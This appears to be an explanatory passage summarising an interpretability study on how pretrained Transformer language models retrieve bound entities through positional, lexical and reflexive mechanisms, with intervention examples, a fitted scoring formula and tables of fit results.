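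Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that pretrained Transformers combine three ways of retrieving, rather than the one assumed in the comparison so far. They studied nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on texts that link people or things in short statements.

Their interchange intervention uses two prompts. In the original, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the alternative, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters run the original prompt but replace the vector at its last token with the one from the alternative. The new answer depends on what information that vector carries:

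| What the vector carries | Answer after the replacement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the right statement | jam | The alternative asks about its second statement, and jam is in the original's second |
| The name in the question | ale | The alternative asks about Ann, who loves ale in the original |
| A pointer to the answer's own token | pie | Pie is the answer in the alternative |
| Nothing used for retrieval | tea | The original answer stays the same |

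Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the three methods positional, lexical and reflexive. The lexical method resembles induction, and the positional method resembles the position-based algorithm that Elhage and colleagues described.

The reflexive method solves a problem that doesn't arise in standard AR. Suppose the context is "Ann loves pie" and the question is "Who loves pie?". The answer comes before the cue, and a model that reads left to right can't carry "pie" back to Ann's position. It therefore needs an earlier step that uses "pie" to find Ann and creates a pointer to her name.

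Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the vector held a pointer or the answer itself by replacing it with the vector from an alternative prompt whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original. At the layer where they had found the effect, the model did not output the new word, because the pointer had no matching word in the original prompt. The same replacement one layer later did make the model output the new word, so by then the vector held the answer.

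With 20 statements in the prompt, position almost completely determined the result for the first and last statements, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers came from statements near the indicated position, so the positional signal seemed to be imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper. The model relied mainly on the lexical method when the answer was the last item in its statement, and on the reflexive method when it was the first.

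Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined these effects in a formula for the score of the candidate in statement $i$:

$$Y_i = w_P\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_L\,[i=i_L] + w_R\,[i=i_R].$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive methods select. The positional term is a bell curve that widens in the middle of the list. The lexical and reflexive terms each add to a single candidate, with a weight that depends on that candidate's place in the list.

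They fitted the formula to interventions on Gemma-2-2B with every combination of the three positions (20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000), holding back 15% of the combinations for testing. The table shows how closely the formula's predicted probabilities matched the model's, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Prediction | Answer first in its statement | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three methods | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
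| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every candidate | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting from one exact position averages 0.44, worse than treating all candidates as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one candidate that is often wrong. The full formula fits well, but each target was an average over 150 interventions and covered only the 20 candidates, so the formula describes the model's typical behaviour and may predict single answers less well.

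Earlier studies that used two or three statements found good evidence only for the positional method. In such a short list, nearly every statement is at the beginning or the end, where the positional method works best. The number of statements in a test can therefore determine which mechanism an experimenter finds, even in the same model.

The mixture also depends on how much text separates the statements. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler between them, the three methods kept about the same influence even after the prompts had grown ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical method was weaker, and position carried almost no information about the first half of the list except for its first statement. All nine models were Transformers, so it remains unknown whether pretrained Mamba models mix retrieval methods in the same way.
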